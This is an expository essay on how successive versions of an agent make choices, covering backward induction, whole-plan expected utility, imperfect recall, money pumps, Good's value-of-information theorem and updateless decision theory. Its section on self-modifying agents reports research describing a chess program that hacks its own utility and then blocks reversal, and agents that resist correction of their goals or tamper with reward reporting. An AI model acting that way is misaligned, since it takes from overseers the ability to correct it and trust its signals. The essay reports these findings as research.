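Suppose that each day the current version can do good work worth 2, routine work worth 1, or nothing, worth 0. All versions share the goal of maximizing the total value from the current day onwards, with each day counting 0.9 times as much as the day before. Each version does routine work if every earlier version has done so, and otherwise does nothing.

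Routine work every day is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. If A0 does good work instead, it gets 2 today and nothing afterwards, because all its successors will stop working. So A0 does routine work, and every later version does the same for the same reason. Each version is right about its successors and could not do better by changing only its own choice, but good work every day would be worth 20 to each of them.

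This pattern rests on a threat that the successors have no good reason to carry out. If A0 did good work anyway, A1 would expect its successors to do nothing no matter what A1 did, so it would be better off doing good work today than doing nothing. If we require every version's choice to be best after *every* possible past, as subgame perfection does, good work every day is the only stable pattern. This is because the versions share a goal and the distant future counts for little, so any plan that falls short of the best one can be improved by a finite number of changes, and therefore also by a single change at some point.

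The stricter test no longer guarantees a good result if the versions are biased towards the present. Suppose writing a page has a utility of −4 on the day and 6 later. Each version counts today's utility in full and halves all later utility. To the current version, a page written today is worth −4 + 3 = −1, and a page written on any later day is worth (−4 + 6)/2 = 1. It therefore wants its successors to write but prefers not to write today.

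At least two patterns pass the test:

- *Distrust*: no version ever writes. Writing today would cost the current version 1 and would not lead any successor to write, so it does not write.
- *Trust*: every version writes, but if one fails to write when it should, the next two take a break before writing resumes. Writing today costs the current version 1. Not writing would cost it the pages of its next two successors, worth 2 in total, so it writes. During a break, writing would cost 1 and change nothing, so a version that is due a break takes it.

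Every version prefers the pattern of trust, in which it loses 1 today and gains 1 on every later day. But an agent that starts with distrust can continue that way forever, even though each version predicts its successors correctly and makes its best choice.

In the button example, a fixed last step saved the agent from endless delay, but here it would stop every version from writing. The last version does not write because it has no successors to influence. The version before it knows that its choice will make no difference to the last one, so it does not write either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier version, so backward induction leads to distrust on any finite line.

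O'Donoghue and Rabin mention that people who disagree with themselves about when to do something can end up in a kind of bargaining with themselves, and they credit the psychologist George Ainslie in particular with emphasising this. In the example, A0 could try to start the better pattern by writing a page, but this would work only if its successors took that as a reason to write too. By A0's own values, the attempt is worthwhile if A0 expects it to lead to more than one extra page later.

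## Expected utility over whole plans, compared with backward induction

In backward induction, A0 chooses one act and predicts the later ones. In the second decision model, A0 chooses a whole *plan*, a rule that gives an action for every situation any version may face. A0 uses its own utilities and probabilities to calculate each plan's expected utility, assuming that every version will carry the plan out, and adopts a plan with the highest expected utility. *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) contrasts the two approaches by timing. A *normal form* solution specifies all future decisions at the start, while an *extensive form* solution lets the agent make each decision when it arises.

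The utilities belong to complete histories, not to single stages of an agent's life. In *Aggregating utility across time*, Wolfgang Schwarz explains why adding up the stages does not work. Eleven stages worth 1 each have a higher total than one stage worth 10. But the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, and subtracting 2 from every number changes the totals to −11 and 8, which reverses the ranking. Schwarz therefore takes the utility of a sequence to measure how much the agent prefers it to others. Since preferences can change, he adds that the relevant ones at the first choice point are those the agent has then. The plan model uses the same ranking. But Schwarz also thinks that A0 should treat its future self like another agent, which is how backward induction proceeds.

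### When the two models agree

Huntley and Troffaes give the example of a walker who can buy a newspaper with a weather forecast before deciding whether to take a waterproof. Without the newspaper, the utilities are:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the waterproof | 10 | 15 |
| Leave it | 5 | 20 |

Buying the newspaper costs 1. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely, and the forecast is right four times out of five in either case.

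Using backward induction, the walker first considers what to do after reading the forecast. If the forecast is rain, taking the waterproof is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 14 = 10, and leaving it is worth 7. If the forecast is dry weather, taking it is worth 13 and leaving it is worth 16. The walker would therefore follow the forecast, so buying the newspaper is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 16 = 13. Without the newspaper, both options are worth 12.5, so the walker buys it.

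To use the plan model, we compare complete plans. Leaving aside what a plan prescribes in situations it never leads to, there are six:

| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| No newspaper, take the waterproof | 12.5 |
| No newspaper, leave it | 12.5 |
| Newspaper, take it whatever the forecast | 11.5 |
| Newspaper, leave it whatever the forecast | 11.5 |
| Newspaper, follow the forecast | 13 |
| Newspaper, do the opposite | 10 |

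The best plan is the one that backward induction selects, and its value is the same. This holds on every finite tree that meets four conditions:

1. *Fixed utility*: all versions give each history the same utility.
2. *Conditioning*: each version's probabilities are A0's, conditional on what the agent has observed since.
3. *Perfect recall*: each version knows everything its predecessors observed and did.
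4. *No reaction*: the chances and utilities depend on what happens and what the agent does, but not on what its plan prescribes for other situations.

If the agent has perfect recall, we can draw the tree so that each choice point represents everything the agent has observed and done so far. Let B(n) be the value that backward induction gives to a point n, and let M(n) be the highest expected utility that any plan can achieve from n onwards. We prove that B(n) = M(n) by working back from the ends of the tree.

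- *At an end*, both are the utility of the history, on which all versions agree.
- *At a chance point*, let the branches lead to n₁, n₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. B(n) is the sum of the pᵢ × B(nᵢ). Any plan's value at n is the same kind of weighted sum, because later versions use the same probabilities. Later versions also know which branch they are on, so one plan can contain the best instructions for each branch, and the instructions for one branch do not affect the value of another. So M(n) is the sum of the pᵢ × M(nᵢ). If B and M are equal on the branches, they are equal at n.
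- *At a choice point*, a plan selects one option and has the value of its instructions from there on. So M(n) is the largest of the M(nᵢ). A version that reasons by backward induction selects the largest of the B(nᵢ). If B and M are equal after each option, they are again equal at n.

Since the tree is finite, the argument eventually reaches A0's first choice.

The two models agree on the value, but a best plan may still prescribe a bad act at a point it never reaches. Suppose the newspaper costs 2. Buying it and following the forecast is now worth 12, so the walker does better without it. The plan "do not buy the newspaper, take the waterproof, but if you have bought the newspaper, do the opposite of what it forecasts" is worth 12.5, as much as any other plan. Its last instruction is foolish but does not lower the plan's value, because the walker never buys the newspaper. Backward induction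 excludes this plan.

A best plan cannot contain such an instruction at a point that the agent has a positive chance of reaching, since correcting it would raise the plan's value. It can contain one on a branch with probability zero, just as it can after an unchosen option, because instructions there do not affect the plan's value. Hammond's *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022) allows only positive probabilities at chance points. Unchecked instructions matter for an agent that makes mistakes, because if A0 buys the newspaper by accident, A1 inherits an instruction that nobody had a reason to check.

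### Changed preferences

The review example violates the fixed-utility condition. Under the plan model, A0 adopts "accept and write", which is worth 10 to it, whereas under backward induction it declines and gets 5.

A0 gets the 10 only if A1 carries out the plan. If A1 acts on its own preferences instead, A0 ends up with 0, as a naive agent would.

Backward induction has a different drawback. According to the abstract of Hammond's 1976 paper on changing tastes, listed in the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, the choices of both naive and sophisticated agents probably will not correspond to a preference relation. In the review example, A0 would choose the written review if it could choose directly among the three outcomes, perhaps by signing a contract to write, but it declines when the same outcomes come at the end of two successive choices. No single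 ranking of the outcomes explains both choices. Huntley and Troffaes call two trees *strategically equivalent* if their plans lead to the same set of possible results. An agent that ranks whole plans gets the same result in both trees, but a sophisticated agent whose preferences change may not.

A failure of conditioning can have the same effect. In the LSQ drug example, A0 and A1 may both want to survive, but A1 is convinced that it can fly and would step off a roof that A0 planned to stay on.

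### Imperfect recall

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced the absent-minded driver in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. The driver has to pass the first exit and leave the road at the second, but the exits look the same, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

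A plan cannot tell him to continue at the first exit and leave at the second, because he could not follow it. It can only give one probability p of continuing, which applies at every exit. His expected utility is then

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The maximum is at p = 2/3, where the plan is worth 4/3. Always continuing is worth 1, and always leaving is worth 0.

The formula contains p² because the same instruction applies twice. According to *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), finding the best plan under imperfect recall amounts in general to maximising a polynomial, and every problem of maximising a polynomial over probabilities of this kind corresponds to a decision problem with imperfect recall.

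Backward induction needs a choice that the agent can recognise as its last. If we ignored the driver's forgetfulness, the algorithm would have him continue at the first exit and leave at the second, for a value of 4 that he cannot secure. To compare the plan with the choices of individual versions, we consider the decision of a driver who is at an exit. He always reaches the first exit, and if he continues with probability p = 2/3, he reaches the second on two trips out of three. When he is at an exit, the probability he assigns to its being the first is therefore 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5.

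Suppose he can now choose a new probability q of continuing, for this exit and any later one. Its expected utility is

0.6 × (4q − 3q²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3q) = 1.6 + 1.2q − 1.8q²

Keeping q at 2/3 is worth 1.6, but lowering it to 1/3 is worth 1.8. The driver now wants to abandon his plan, although he always knew he would reach an exit and his preferences have not changed. The only probability he would not want to revise in this way is 4/9, which is worth just 32/27, or about 1.19, at the start.

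Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. As Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, report their argument, a driver at one exit can determine only what he does there. What he does at the other exit is fixed, and he knows that he reasons the same way at both. If he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, his options at this one are:

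- Continue: 0.6 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6
- Leave: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

Since the two are equal, he has no reason to depart from the plan. No other probability passes this test, so versions treated as separate players in this way also get 4/3. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) adopts the same approach and explains that an absent-minded player will forget having deviated.

Part of this result is general. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) describes two ways of treating the versions as players. Under both, a best plan is always an *equilibrium*, meaning no version gains by departing from it alone. But there may be other equilibria. Suppose A0 and A1 each go left or right, and A1 does not know what A0 did. Both going right is worth 2, both going left is worth 1, and anything else is worth 0. If each expects the other to go left,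 both go left. This would still be true if both going right were worth a million, and *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) concludes that such equilibria can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan.

The reply by Aumann and colleagues depends on the driver having no control over what he does at the other exit, but a program that can rewrite itself may have such control. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a similar case. At each exit, the driver consults a program that calculates his probability of continuing. He can accept its answer or replace the program with one that uses a different fixed probability from then on. If he assumes that he accepted the answer at any earlier exit, replacing 2/3 with 1/3 appears to raise his expected utility from 1.6 to 1.8. But a driver who reasons this way will replace the program at the first exit. He will then continue with probability 1/3 at both exits and get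 1 on average, less than the 4/3 he would have averaged with 2/3.

Joseph Halpern's solution is to have the driver assume that he is at the first exit whenever he reconsiders his plan, in which case 2/3 remains the best probability. Piccione and Rubinstein ask why a driver who confirms the plan should rule out being at the second exit. The objection is fair in general, but a program that runs the same code at both exits can be sure that if it replaces itself at all, it does so at the first.

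Even a driver who keeps to the plan values it differently on the road. Adam Grove and Halpern point out that before setting out, he would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip, but he would refuse that price at an exit, where he values the trip at 1.6. The value rises because trips that pass two exits count twice. If we divide each trip's weight by the number of exits on it, the value is 4/3 again.

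### A world that reacts to the plan

In the *counterfactual mugging* thought experiment, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for 10. On tails, it pays the agent 100 if it predicted that the agent would have paid on heads.

The plan "pay on heads" has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = 45, and the plan "refuse" has an expected utility of 0, so on the plan model A0 plans to pay. Under backward induction, an A1 that has seen heads compares losing 10 with losing nothing, and refuses. The predictor predicts the refusal and pays nothing on tails, so A0's expected utility is 0.

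A1 has the same utilities as A0, remembers everything and has updated correctly. The models differ because the payment on tails depends on the instruction for heads, so choosing the best instruction for each branch separately no longer gives the best plan. If the prediction is right with probability a under either plan, planning to pay is worth 50a − 5 and planning to refuse is worth 50 − 50a. Paying is therefore the better plan even with an imperfect prediction, provided a is above 0.55.

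If A0 can bind A1 before the coin toss, the models again give the same result, because binding is then one of A0's own acts and is worth 45. Schwarz's blog archive *Posts on: Decision Theory* explains that binding turns the future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making a decision. He considers it uncontroversial that an agent in Newcomb's Problem, a related puzzle about a predictor, should bind itself if it can do so before the prediction. The dispute is about what A1 should do when it is free to choose, and updateless decision theory recommends that A1 follow the plan.

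Choosing act by act can also look better than following the best plan. In Schwarz's example *Middle Knowledge*, an agent chooses between two doors. The left door leads to a box containing $7. The right door leads to a black box and a white box, and the agent may take only one. A psychologist has worked out which of these two the agent would take and has put $10 in it and nothing in the other.

Suppose the agent does not know which box that is and treats the contents as fixed. "Right door, then black" and "right door, then white" are each worth 5 to it, so the best plan is to go left for 7. But the agent also knows that whichever box it *would* take contains $10, so going through the right door and leaving the second choice for later is worth 10. If the agent instead evaluates each plan assuming the psychologist foresaw it, both plans that begin with the right door are worth 10, and the conflict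 disappears.

### Giving up expected utility

So far, both models have used expected utility. Consider an agent with these two preferences:

- It prefers 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000.
- It prefers a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000.

Many people find both preferences reasonable, but no utility function for money fits them. Let the utility of nothing be 0. The first preference then requires u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000), the reverse of the second preference. The agent violates the *independence axiom*, which requires an agent that prefers one lottery to another to keep that preference when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportions. Here the third lottery gives nothing for certain and has a weight of 75%.

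Now suppose there is a 75% chance that the agent immediately gets nothing and the problem ends. Otherwise, A1 chooses between a certain 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000. For A0, planning to take the gamble gives a 20% chance of 4,000, and planning to take the sure amount gives a 25% chance of 3,000. A0 prefers the plan to gamble. But by the first preference, A1 would take the sure amount, so backward induction gives A0 a 25% chance of 3,000.

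| Condition dropped | Example | Best plan | Choice by each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed utility | Review | accept and write: 10 | decline: 5 |
| Perfect recall | Driver | continue with probability 2/3: 4/3 | 4/3 if a version controls only its own exit, 32/27 if it controls both |
| No reaction | Counterfactual mugging | pay: 45 | refuse: 0 |
| Expected utility | Two-stage lottery | 20% chance of 4,000 | 25% chance of 3,000 |

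### Should plans and choices agree?

Hammond's *consequentialism* is the most systematic argument against the agent in the two-stage lottery. It requires the agent's behaviour to amount to choosing the best available consequences in every finite decision tree, and from every later point in a tree. When A1 faces its choice, the rest of the tree is the same as one in which the agent simply chooses between 3,000 and the gamble. The agent takes the 3,000 in that simpler tree, so A1 must take it too. Seen from the start, the agent has then chosen a 25% chance of 3,000 when a 20% chance of 4,000 was available. Its second preference must therefore be a mistake.

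Hammond derives from this requirement a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies the independence axiom and a similar principle for events without known probabilities. Representing the ranking by expected utility requires further assumptions, including continuity. An agent that first minimises the chance of one outcome, and considers other outcomes only to break ties, satisfies Hammond's requirement but has no single utility function.

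Hammond presents the theory as a way to avoid predictable regret, meaning regret over mistakes the agent could have foreseen, not over bad luck. He borrows an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man buying a new car adds a $93.85 radio because the difference in price seems trifling, then realises that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car. Hammond does not require agents to keep their plans. A0's plan may conflict with A1's later plan, but Hammond considers this irrelevant because only the agent's actual moves determine the consequences.

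The economist Mark Machina replied in 1989 that this argument assumes its conclusion. An agent that violates independence cares about risks in combination, and Machina saw no reason for it to ignore a risk just because the risk has passed. A1 should compare the two lotteries as they looked at the start, including the 75% chance of nothing that it has survived. It then prefers the gamble, just as A0 did, and carries out the plan.

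In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, and she prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. If she considered only the future, she would want to toss again after every result. But she has no reason to, because the child who lost has already had a fair chance.

The example is persuasive about fairness, but it is less clear that a past risk should matter to someone who cares only about money. Two versions with the same wealth and the same options would choose differently because one of them had earlier risked ending up with nothing. The agent would also have to decide how far back to look, and a version that had forgotten the earlier risk could not apply the rule.

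Huntley and Troffaes show how much is required for an agent's plans to agree with its later choices, even without probabilities or utilities. They call a method of solving decision trees *subtree perfect* if, for any part of a tree that the agent may reach, it prescribes exactly what it would prescribe for that part alone. A method that compares the results of whole plans is subtree perfect if and only if the agent has a complete and transitive ranking, obeys a version of independence, and does not distinguish between options that have become equivalent.

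An agent that cannot rank all its options shows what can go wrong. Suppose it rejects an option only if another is at least as good in all weather and sometimes better:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 5 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

A0 can take Z or let A1 choose between X and Y. A0 may pass up Z in the hope of getting Y. But A1 finds X acceptable when the only alternative is Y, and if it takes X, the agent does worse than with Z whatever the weather. A1 can avoid this by remembering that A0 turned down Z and therefore choosing Y, but its choice then depends on the past as well as on the options that remain.

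### Paying for a choice one already has

Critics of agents that violate independence also use *money pumps*, sequences of choices that leave an agent worse off than it needed to be. A simple one exploits an agent that does not look ahead. Suppose the agent holds a ticket for a 25% chance of 3,000. It pays a small fee so that, if the ticket wins, it will get an 80% chance of 4,000 instead of the 3,000. When the ticket wins, the agent pays another fee to switch back to the 3,000.

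An agent that reasons by backward induction would foresee the second exchange. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses backward induction to defend such arguments even when they target agents with this foresight. In the two-stage lottery, A0 foresees that A1 will take the sure amount. A0 will pay a small enough fee to remove that option in advance, which leaves it with a 20% chance of 4,000. But the agent could have had the same chance without the fee if A1 had taken the gamble, so whatever happens, it has less money than it would have had under that plan.

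The argument works only against an agent that chooses by backward induction. Machina's A1 would take the gamble anyway, so its A0 would not pay. An agent that makes *resolute choices*, as the philosopher Edward McClennen proposed in 1990, adopts the best plan and keeps to it, so it would not pay either. A resolute A1 would also take the gamble, but because that is the plan, even though it may prefer the sure 3,000.

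Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, uses the example of Irene to explain why, according to McClennen, A1 should comply. Irene wants to diet but knows that she will later want to stop. She can have her dentist wire her jaw shut in advance.

| | Keep to the diet | Wire the jaw | Abandon the diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Irene | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Later Irene | 3 | 1 | 5 |

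The earlier Irene reasons by backward induction, expects the diet to fail, and has her jaw wired. Both versions of her would have been better off if she had left her jaw unwired and dieted. McClennen argues that this gives the later Irene a reason to keep to the diet, and Piper adds that gratitude and relief at having avoided the wire can help her do so.

The obvious objection is that once the later Irene is choosing, the dentist is no longer a threat, and she gets 5 by abandoning the diet but only 3 by keeping to it. Her situation resembles counterfactual mugging, with the earlier Irene in the predictor's place. The earlier Irene leaves the jaw free only if she expects the later one to comply, so the later Irene benefits from being *disposed* to comply, even though complying itself leaves her worse off. Someone who thinks that A1 should pay the predictor has a similar reason to think that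 Irene should keep to her diet. McClennen's argument also requires that both versions gain, so it gives the reluctant reviewer a reason to write only if A1 prefers writing the review to A0 having declined.

Schwarz's *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* questions the usual argument for maximising expected utility. The first step of that argument is that an agent that does not maximise expected utility violates certain axioms, and the second is that an agent that violates the axioms will accept avoidable losses. Schwarz objects that both steps fail if agents may care about anything at all. If an outcome includes everything that matters to the agent, it may include how the agent came to choose it. The same outcome then cannot appear at several points in a tree, and we cannot make it a prize in whatever lottery we choose.

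The two-stage lottery illustrates the problem. Suppose the agent minds ending up with nothing after turning down a certain 3,000, and its utilities are:

- 4,000: 100
- 3,000: 78
- Nothing: 0
- Nothing, after turning down a certain 3,000: −20

A certain 3,000 is worth 78, and an 80% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 = 76. As single tickets, a 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 20 and a 25% chance of 3,000 is worth 19.5. The agent therefore prefers the 3,000 in the first choice and the chance of 4,000 in the second, a supposedly irrational pair of preferences, while still maximising expected utility.

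In the two-stage lottery, the plan to gamble is now worth 0.25 × 76 = 19 and the plan to take the sure amount is worth 19.5, so A1 takes the sure amount in both models. If A0 pays to remove that option, it loses money but not utility, because removing the option spares it a disappointment that it could not otherwise have avoided while gambling.

Schwarz suggests repairing the argument by considering an agent that cares only about money. If such an agent should maximise expected utility when it chooses between monetary lotteries, any correct general rule must give the same result in that case, and maximising expected utility may be the simplest rule that does. He acknowledges that this last step is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof, and that many details are missing.

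Thoma (2017) argues in *Advice for the Steady* that the usual defences equivocate about what makes a choice successful. If the standard is the agent's preferences over whole lotteries, its choices may satisfy them even when it loses money. If the standard is a more basic desire, such as the desire for money, a loss is a failure, but the agent may then have reason to avoid it by acting against its preferences over lotteries or adjusting them for a while, without giving them up for good. Thoma concludes that the axioms bind only agents that want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across situations. A0 may well want this if it has to rely on A1, but that is a further desire that rationality does not require of every agent.

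### Whose ranking decides

The plan model applies A0's ranking to every choice, including those A1 will make. In backward induction, each version applies its own ranking to its own choices. But when A0 decides, it still treats A1's preferences only as evidence of what A1 will do, so backward induction is less even-handed than it may seem.

In a case from Pettigrew, Fernando can sign a binding commitment now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, although he knows that after retiring he will prefer to give the money to his children. He signs now and cannot undo it later, so both models have him sign, and his later preference does not affect the decision in either.

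Pettigrew proposes instead choosing by a weighted average of the utilities of past, present and future selves. If we assume that Irene's two rows of numbers are on the same scale and give each version half the weight, keeping to the diet is worth 4, abandoning it 3 and wiring her jaw 2.5. Keeping to the diet is best as long as the earlier Irene has more than a third of the weight. But the later Irene may still choose by her own ranking, in which case the diet fails. Of the two remaining options, abandoning the diet then has the higher average, 3 against 2.5 for wiring her jaw.

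## When an expected utility maximiser leaves its successor unchanged

In the review example, A0 distrusts A1 because the two versions want different things. If A1 will share A0's utilities and know more, A0 usually does best to leave the choice to A1. The statistician I. J. Good gave a short proof of this in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies its forerunners as an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage.

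### A better-informed successor

*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) contains a small example in which an investor chooses between a stock and a bond. The world is in one of two states, and the investor's utilities are:

| | State 1 (chance 2/3) | State 2 (chance 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | 3 | −4 |
| Bond | 1 | 1 |

If A0 chooses today, the stock has an expected utility of 2/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 4 = 2/3, so A0 buys the bond, which is worth 1. If A1 will learn the state before choosing, it will buy the stock in state 1 and the bond in state 2. Leaving the choice to A1 is therefore worth 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 1 = 7/3, which is 4/3 more than buying the bond today.

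For the general proof, let f(e, a) be the probability that A1 observes e, multiplied by the expected utility of act a given e. If A0 chooses now, it has to pick one act for all observations. If A1 chooses, it can pick a different act for each:

- A0 chooses now: the maximum over a of the sum over e of f(e, a)
- A1 chooses later: the sum over e of the maximum over a of f(e, a)

The expected utility of letting A1 choose after making an observation cannot be lower than that of A0 choosing now, because A1 could always pick the act that A0 would have picked. The two are equal only if a single act is best whatever A1 observes. I. J. Good also treated consulting one's own records as an observation, so an agent should read its predecessors' notes if doing so takes no time or resources.

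The proof depends on several conditions. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, and London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, discuss the main ones:

- *The observation is free.*
- *Observing does not change the states or the options.* Skyrms's counterexample comes from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure.
- *A0 is certain that A1 will update by conditionalization and then maximise expected utility.* Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes. He also imagines a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst act.
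- *A0 has precise probabilities.* *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, given plausible rules for how such agents decide.

Skyrms shows that it is enough for A0 to obey a form of the reflection principle, treating A1's future probabilities as an expert's. A1 does not have to conditionalize on any particular piece of evidence. In the example, if A1 gives state 1 a probability of p, the stock has an expected utility of 7p − 4, so A1 buys it if p is above 5/7. Suppose A1 will only think longer, and A0 expects it to end up at 5/6 or 1/2 with equal probability. The average is 2/3, as Reflection requires. A1 would buy the stock at 5/6, for an expected utility of 11/6, and the bond at 1/2, for an expected utility of 1. Waiting therefore has an expected utility of 17/12, or about 1.42, which is still better than buying the bond today.

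If a drug like LSQ will instead make A1 certain of state 1, A1 would buy the stock, which has an expected value of only 2/3 under A0's probabilities. A0 should therefore buy the bond before the drug takes effect.

Schwarz argues in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the usual proof relies on further, unstated assumptions. For example, a reader who wants to enjoy a crime novel should not find out who the villain is before choosing a book, even if the information is free. In a variant of his *Middle Knowledge* example, a psychologist puts a dollar in the box she thinks the agent would take without further evidence. The agent can count on the dollar if it chooses without reading anything, but if it first reads a note that is 90% likely to name the right box, it will follow the note and expect only 90 cents.

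Newcomb's Problem is a counterexample for agents that treat their own acts as evidence about the world. A predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone and leave a visible thousand dollars behind. The agent may look inside the closed box before choosing, and the predictor took this option into account. Such an agent refuses to look, because after looking it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty. In all three cases, whether A1 is informed matters apart from what A1 learns.

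### Three ways to value the future

Good's theorem assumes that A1 keeps A0's utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can replace it. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary act and its next version's utility function. Choosing the utility function gives the agent as much control as choosing the next version's policy directly, because any policy is optimal for a utility function that rewards following it.

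Everitt and colleagues define three ways for such an agent to calculate the value of its options. The definitions differ in which utility function the agent uses to score future outcomes and which policy it uses to predict its later acts.

| Value function | Utility function that scores the future | Policy that predicts later acts |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one the agent will have at the time | either of the two below |
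| Ignorant | the current one | the current one |
| Realistic | the current one | the one the successor will actually have |

Suppose a program assigns utility 10 to a published review and 0 to anything else. Its current policy is to write the review tomorrow, and the review would have a 0.8 chance of being published. Today's version, A0, can keep its utility function or replace it with one that assigns 10 to every outcome. With the new function, tomorrow's version, A1, would have no reason to write, so we assume it would do nothing.

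| A0's value function | Keep | Replace | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | replace |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | either |
| Realistic | 8 | 0 | keep |

A hedonistic A0 assigns a value of 10 to replacing its utility function because A1 will then be fully satisfied whatever happens. An ignorant A0 uses the original utility function but predicts that A1 will write in either case, so it values both options equally. Only a realistic A0 both predicts that a modified A1 would not write and counts this as a loss. By the original utility function, the agent gets 8 if it keeps the function and 0 if it replaces it.

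Everitt and colleagues illustrate hedonistic self-modification with a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets the program submit a command that permanently sets its utility to the maximum, after which its only goal is to prevent anyone from reversing the change. They prove that a hedonistic agent always achieves its highest possible value by making such a change, and that an ignorant agent is indifferent to changes in its later policy, so it may damage itself by accident.

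A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy makes only harmless modifications. Suppose the current version chooses optimally by the initial agent's utility function. If it chose a successor that would act suboptimally after some observation, its expected utility would fall, because the agent gives every observation a positive probability. So it chooses a successor that also acts optimally, and the same reasoning applies to that successor. The guarantee covers only situations the agent can reach, so the successor may have a bad policy for other situations.

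*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent will not change its utility function if it modifies itself only when its present utility function rates the change as a strict improvement. The result of Everitt and colleagues also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily. This matters because the danger to the ignorant agent comes from choosing carelessly between modifications that seem equally good.

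"Safe" here means faithful to the first utility function, and Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that a realistic agent does well by that standard. If the designers made a mistake in the function, the agent will resist correction. If the function is supposed to change as the agent learns, the agent will want to stop learning. It may also stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers expected utility. The theorem doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the software that reports whether it has won, because this changes the program's input but not its utility function. The proof assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do.

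A realistic agent leaves its successor unchanged only if the successor already serves its goals. In the original review example, A1 prefers not to write the review. If a realistic A0 could rewrite A1's preferences, it would accept the review and make A1 want to write it, which would give a value of 10.

Some changes of values can still benefit an agent by its own standards. London and Mohseni consider an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. On reflection, they realise that "divide the orange" covers several options, and that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker the rind. Suppose A0 values dividing the orange at 5. It expects closer thought to reveal two equally likely ways to divide it, one worth 7 and the other 3, but does not know which is which. The average is still 5, but a future version that can tell them apart can choose the one worth 7.

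London and Mohseni prove that such refinement has positive expected value under broad conditions. One condition, a reflection principle for values, is that A0's present valuation of an option equals the valuation it expects to have on average after reflection. They restrict the result to changes that make existing commitments more precise, so it gives A0 no reason to welcome an A1 that has stopped caring about the review.

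### Trust and updateless choice

A realistic agent has to work out how each possible successor would act, but under Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Vingean principle*, a theory of trust cannot rely on such predictions. A0 may know what kind of agent A1 is and how it makes decisions, but the theory must allow that A0 cannot predict which decisions A1 will make.

Demski and colleagues look for tiling results that meet this requirement. Their agents maximise expected utility and do not need proofs about every act, so they avoid the Löbian obstacle. Their term for an agent at a single decision is *agent-moment*, which corresponds to a version. One agent-moment *trusts* another if it does not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. Tiling then means that earlier versions trust later ones.

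Trust in this sense depends on which modifications A0 can make to A1. A0 may trust A1 when it could only damage A1, but not when it could also teach A1 something. A0 may also trust an A1 it considers mediocre if it cannot improve A1.

Demski and colleagues regard tiling as a test of rationality, since a decision theory that recommends switching to another is in a sense inconsistent. Their candidate for a theory that tiles is *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent chooses what it would have wanted to commit to before it made any observations. It therefore evaluates its options by its original probabilities, so it pays in counterfactual mugging.

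The theory has two forms. In both, E is the expected value by the agent's original probabilities, and u is its utility:

- *UDT 1.0* chooses one act at a time. On observing o, it takes the act a with the highest E(u | I do a when I observe o).
- *UDT 1.1* chooses everything at once. It adopts the policy π with the highest E(u | my policy is π).

Demski and colleagues explain that an updateless agent behaves as if it had updated unless an act in one branch affects the value or probability of other branches.

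The two forms of UDT behave differently in an experiment with two buttons. The agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of doing so, learns that this is the second round, and presses one of the two buttons again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 compares the four policies and presses green twice.

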